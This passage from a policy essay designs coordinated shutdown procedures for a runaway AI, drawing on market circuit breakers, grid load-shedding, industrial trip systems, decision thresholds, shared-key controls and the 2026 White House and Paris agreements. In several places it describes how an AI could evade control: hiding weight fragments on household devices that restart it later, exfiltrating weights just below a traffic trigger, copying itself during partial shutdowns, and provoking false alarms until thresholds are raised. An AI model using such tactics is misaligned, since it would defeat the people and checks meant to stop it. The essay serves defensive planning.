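Suppliers and governments pay in advance into a fund that covers the landlord's lost rent. If the agent turns out to be harmless, the fund also pays the freight company. A separate panel decides on the restart, since the officials who ordered the shutdown might not want to admit a mistake. The panel also has to consider whether the AI left something behind. Gruetzemacher describes how an AI could hide pieces of its weights on household devices, with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when containment relaxes. Machines should therefore restart in a "safe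 mode" with restricted functions until investigators have finished.

A drill can expose errors in the plan. For example, a practice run six months earlier might have revealed a forgotten backup radio link that would have kept the agent online. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, recommends shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't take part. It compares this to the hourly test messages on the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Such a drill would show that developers can stop their own services, but a landlord and two network companies would need to practise cutting off a service they don't run.

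### Automatic shutdowns elsewhere

Other industries have used automatic triggers for decades. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall ends the day's trading. Falls of 7% stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and the index did not fall 13% on any of them.

Badly placed thresholds can do harm. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered in about half an hour without reaching the 10% fall that would have stopped trading, and regulators later lowered the first threshold to 7%. In January 2016, China introduced thresholds of 5% and 7%, which were so close together that investors rushed to sell after the first halt, before the second could take effect. On 7 January the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and regulators dropped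 the rule that evening, when it had been in force for four trading days. An AI that knew a total shutdown would follow a partial one might likewise hurry to copy itself during the partial shutdown, so the first step has to include limits on its outgoing traffic.

Power grids disconnect customers automatically when supply falls short, which is called load-shedding. Britain's grid runs at 50 cycles a second and slows when demand exceeds supply. At 48.8 cycles, relays cut off a first block of customers, about 5% of demand, and more blocks follow if the frequency keeps falling. On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike and the loss of two large generators, relays cut off about 1.1 million customers and the grid recovered within minutes. But they also cut off Newcastle Airport. Some trains that still had power shut themselves down and could not restart until a technician reached them, so the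 disruption on the railways lasted far longer than the power cut.

Automatic steps can also be the wrong remedy. When the Spanish and Portuguese grids failed on 28 April 2025, load-shedding began disconnecting customers as designed, but both grids still collapsed within seconds. The failure had started with voltage that was too high, and disconnecting customers tends to raise it further.

Refineries and chemical plants have emergency shutdown systems that close valves when a sensor detects danger. An international standard grades these systems by how often they may fail when needed, and its third level allows one failure in every 1,000 to 10,000 uses. Designers often install three sensors and have the system shut down when any two detect danger. In December 2005, a petrol tank at Buncefield in England overflowed because its gauge had stuck and the separate cut-off switch did not work. Installers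 had left off a padlock that the switch needed, which a proper test would have revealed. The explosion injured 43 people.

Attackers can also target the safety system itself. In 2017 hackers got into the shutdown controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their code contained an error, so the controllers stopped the plant, and investigators found the break-in. Gruetzemacher recommends that an AI system likewise disconnect by default if someone compromises its shutdown mechanism.

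Notification between governments depends more on judgment. The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the 1986 Chernobyl accident until two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months after the accident, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a country to tell others at once about a release that could matter for radiation safety beyond its borders but sets no numerical threshold. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists concluded that it most probably came from the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and no country reported an accident. The US-China incident channel would have the same weakness if each government decided for itself what to report.

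### Where to set the trigger

The earlier test for a shutdown order can be written as a general rule. If a shutdown costs C, and would avoid a loss of L if the AI is dangerous, the coalition should act when the probability of danger, p, satisfies

p > C/L

A shutdown that costs $5 billion and would avoid a loss of $500 billion is worthwhile once the chance of danger passes 1%. If the shutdown would work only half the time, the threshold is 2%.

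Cheaper steps should have lower triggers. If limiting an AI's outgoing traffic costs $50 million and would avoid $100 billion of the loss, it is worth doing once the chance of that loss reaches 0.05%. A full shutdown afterwards would avoid only the remaining $400 billion, so its trigger rises slightly, to 1.25%.

The 1% rule compares acting now with never acting, but often the choice is between acting now and acting tomorrow with better evidence. Suppose one more day would settle whether the AI was dangerous, and that a dangerous AI would do $10 billion of damage in that day. Waiting costs nothing if the AI is harmless and $15 billion if it is dangerous, including $5 billion for the shutdown. Acting today is better only if the probability that the AI is dangerous is above a third. If a day's delay would allow $200 billion of damage, because the AI could copy itself everywhere, the threshold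 falls to about 2.4%. A trigger should therefore depend on how fast the AI could spread as well as how much harm it could do.

### False alarms and alarms set off on purpose

If a coalition always acted when the chance that an AI was dangerous was exactly 1%, it would stop a harmless AI 99 times out of 100. The policy would be worthwhile on average, but people would see 99 apparent mistakes and might scrap the rule long before it prevented a disaster.

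Better evidence can reduce mistakes. Suppose that in a given week one AI in 10,000 is out of control, and that a monitor raises an alarm for 90% of those and 1% of the others. After one alarm, the chance that the AI is out of control is only about 0.9%, because AIs under control are so much more common. If a second, independent monitor with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, the chance rises to about 45%.

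Requiring every monitor to agree before a shutdown would miss some real cases, so the two-out-of-three rule used in chemical plants looks attractive. If each monitor misses 10% of dangerous AIs and raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless ones, the rule would cut those rates to 2.8% and 0.03%. These figures hold only if the monitors make errors independently, and three monitors reading the same falsified logs would be no better than one.

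Someone may also trigger a false alarm on purpose. A rival company could do it to gain customers, a hostile government to disrupt an economy, and a trader to profit from a bet against the developer's shares. The AI itself might set off repeated false alarms until tired staff raised the threshold. A coalition can make this harder by requiring evidence from sources that no single party controls and by punishing false reports. It also helps if the first step causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, since a rival gains little by forcing another company to limit its outgoing traffic for an hour.

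### An AI that stays below the line

An AI that knows the trigger can avoid setting it off. Suppose the shutdown procedure starts when the machines holding an AI's weights send out more than 50 gigabytes in a week. An AI the size of DeepSeek-V3, whose weights take up 671 gigabytes, could send out 49 gigabytes a week and have a full copy elsewhere after 14 weeks.

A limit on the running total would catch this eventually. Another defence is to choose a new secret limit at random each week, between 0 and 50 gigabytes. The AI's chance of getting all its weights out unnoticed would then be less than one in 600,000, however it divided the traffic. But a harmless system that sent 5 gigabytes a week would exceed the limit about once in ten weeks, so a random limit is better suited to triggering an inspection than a shutdown.

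Secrecy conflicts with Schelling's advice, since a commitment influences only those who know about it. A coalition could publish what it will do after a trigger while hiding how it measures the behaviour that sets it off. Companies may also try to avoid setting off a trigger by reading the definition of an incident narrowly. A trigger that paused tests automatically would have given OpenAI's on-call staff less discretion to let testing continue after the network alert of 27 June.

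### What companies and governments have agreed

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have an independent board committee oversee this work. They also agreed to make sure their models do not hack other systems in unintended ways. The accord creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "a start".

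The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

The Paris Call of 9 November comes closer to a shutdown procedure. In the text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. This covers situation A, where a cooperative developer runs the model, but not copies on other people's machines. The signatories also promise rapid alert systems, but agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help on joint action.

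| Part of a procedure | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None reported | None |
| Evidence standard | Each company's own monitoring | Common standards for evaluating models, still to come |
| Decision | Each company | Each company |
| Contact list | None reported, though the companies will meet regularly | Alert systems promised |
| Proof of compliance | Auditors report to the board committee | Outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
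| Compensation and liability cover | None reported | Governments see a need to clarify liability for large-scale damage |
| Order of steps, restart rule, drills | None reported | None |

Both agreements leave out important suppliers. Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, but Amazon and Microsoft did not, although they supply much of the computing power that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Microsoft signed the Paris Call, but Google and Meta did not (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). No utility or network company signed either agreement. The Call started with six governments, and the Dutch government's list also includes Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Call remains open to new signatories (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*).

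Developers already have a channel for warnings. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and dangerous capabilities. Three of them also run the largest clouds, so a warning could reach people who can close accounts. But the agreement covers only sharing information, so no member has to act on a warning.

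California may go further. In a September 2026 order, Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts to consider a mandatory shutoff, but the order does not yet require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

### Proposals for stronger procedures

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing, an early plan for a shared trigger. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the related work and tell the others, who would pause theirs too until they had adequate safeguards. The plan had four versions: public pressure alone, an agreement among developers, a single auditor for all of them, and a legal requirement. It was designed to stop research before a disaster, not to deal with an AI that had already escaped. Each developer would also gain by continuing while its rivals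 paused, a common problem with joint refusals. In June 2026 Anthropic called for coordination that would let developers slow down or pause together, as Paris Guardian's *AI firm urges coordinated slowdown if risks become too high* reported.

Barnett and colleagues list what governments would need to halt dangerous AI work and rate how ready each tool is. They think governments could already set thresholds for training compute, but that defining thresholds for dangerous abilities would take significant effort. This is a problem for writing triggers, because compute is easy to measure but shows little about whether an AI is out of control. In an emergency, they think shutting down an AI confined to data centres would be relatively straightforward, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread to personal computers.

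Gruetzemacher's plan matches the response to the incident. Class 0 covers measures up to closing one data centre, Class 1 covers cloud regions and parts of the network, and Class 2 covers power grids and factories. When control fails by accident, for example because many AI systems react to one another too fast for people to follow, automatic breakers should cut the connections and allow a quick restart. If an AI resists on purpose, officials should escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Class 2 shutdowns should generally not be automatic, because a false alarm could cut off food, water and medical care.

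The grading is sensible, but in the first hour it may be unclear whether the AI is resisting or malfunctioning. A coalition could make the least disruptive, reversible steps automatic in both cases and let officials decide on the rest. The plan leaves out detection and verification, so it doesn't specify what evidence should trigger each class of response.

Several parties could also share control of a switch, so that no single government or company could misuse it. Suppose five organisations each hold a key. In a real emergency, each has an 80% chance of being able to act within an hour. In an ordinary year, each has a 5% chance of having its key stolen or misusing it. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that these events are independent and that misused keys can be combined.

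| Keys needed to shut down | Chance of acting within the hour | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 23% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | Almost zero |

ICANN protects the master key to the internet's domain name system in a similar way. At least three of the seven keyholders at a site must be present before staff can use the key. In February 2020 ICANN postponed one of these ceremonies because a safe would not open. A coalition would need spare keys and a second site in case of a similar failure.

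Shared keys would help most if machines stopped unless the holders kept renewing their permission to run. Suppose four of the five holders must renew it every day. Two refusals would stop the AI, so it would have to win over four holders instead of a single supplier. If each holder missed one day in a hundred by accident, harmless machines would stop about one day in a thousand. But this depends on largely untried controls built into the chips, and it would not stop copies running on chips without them.
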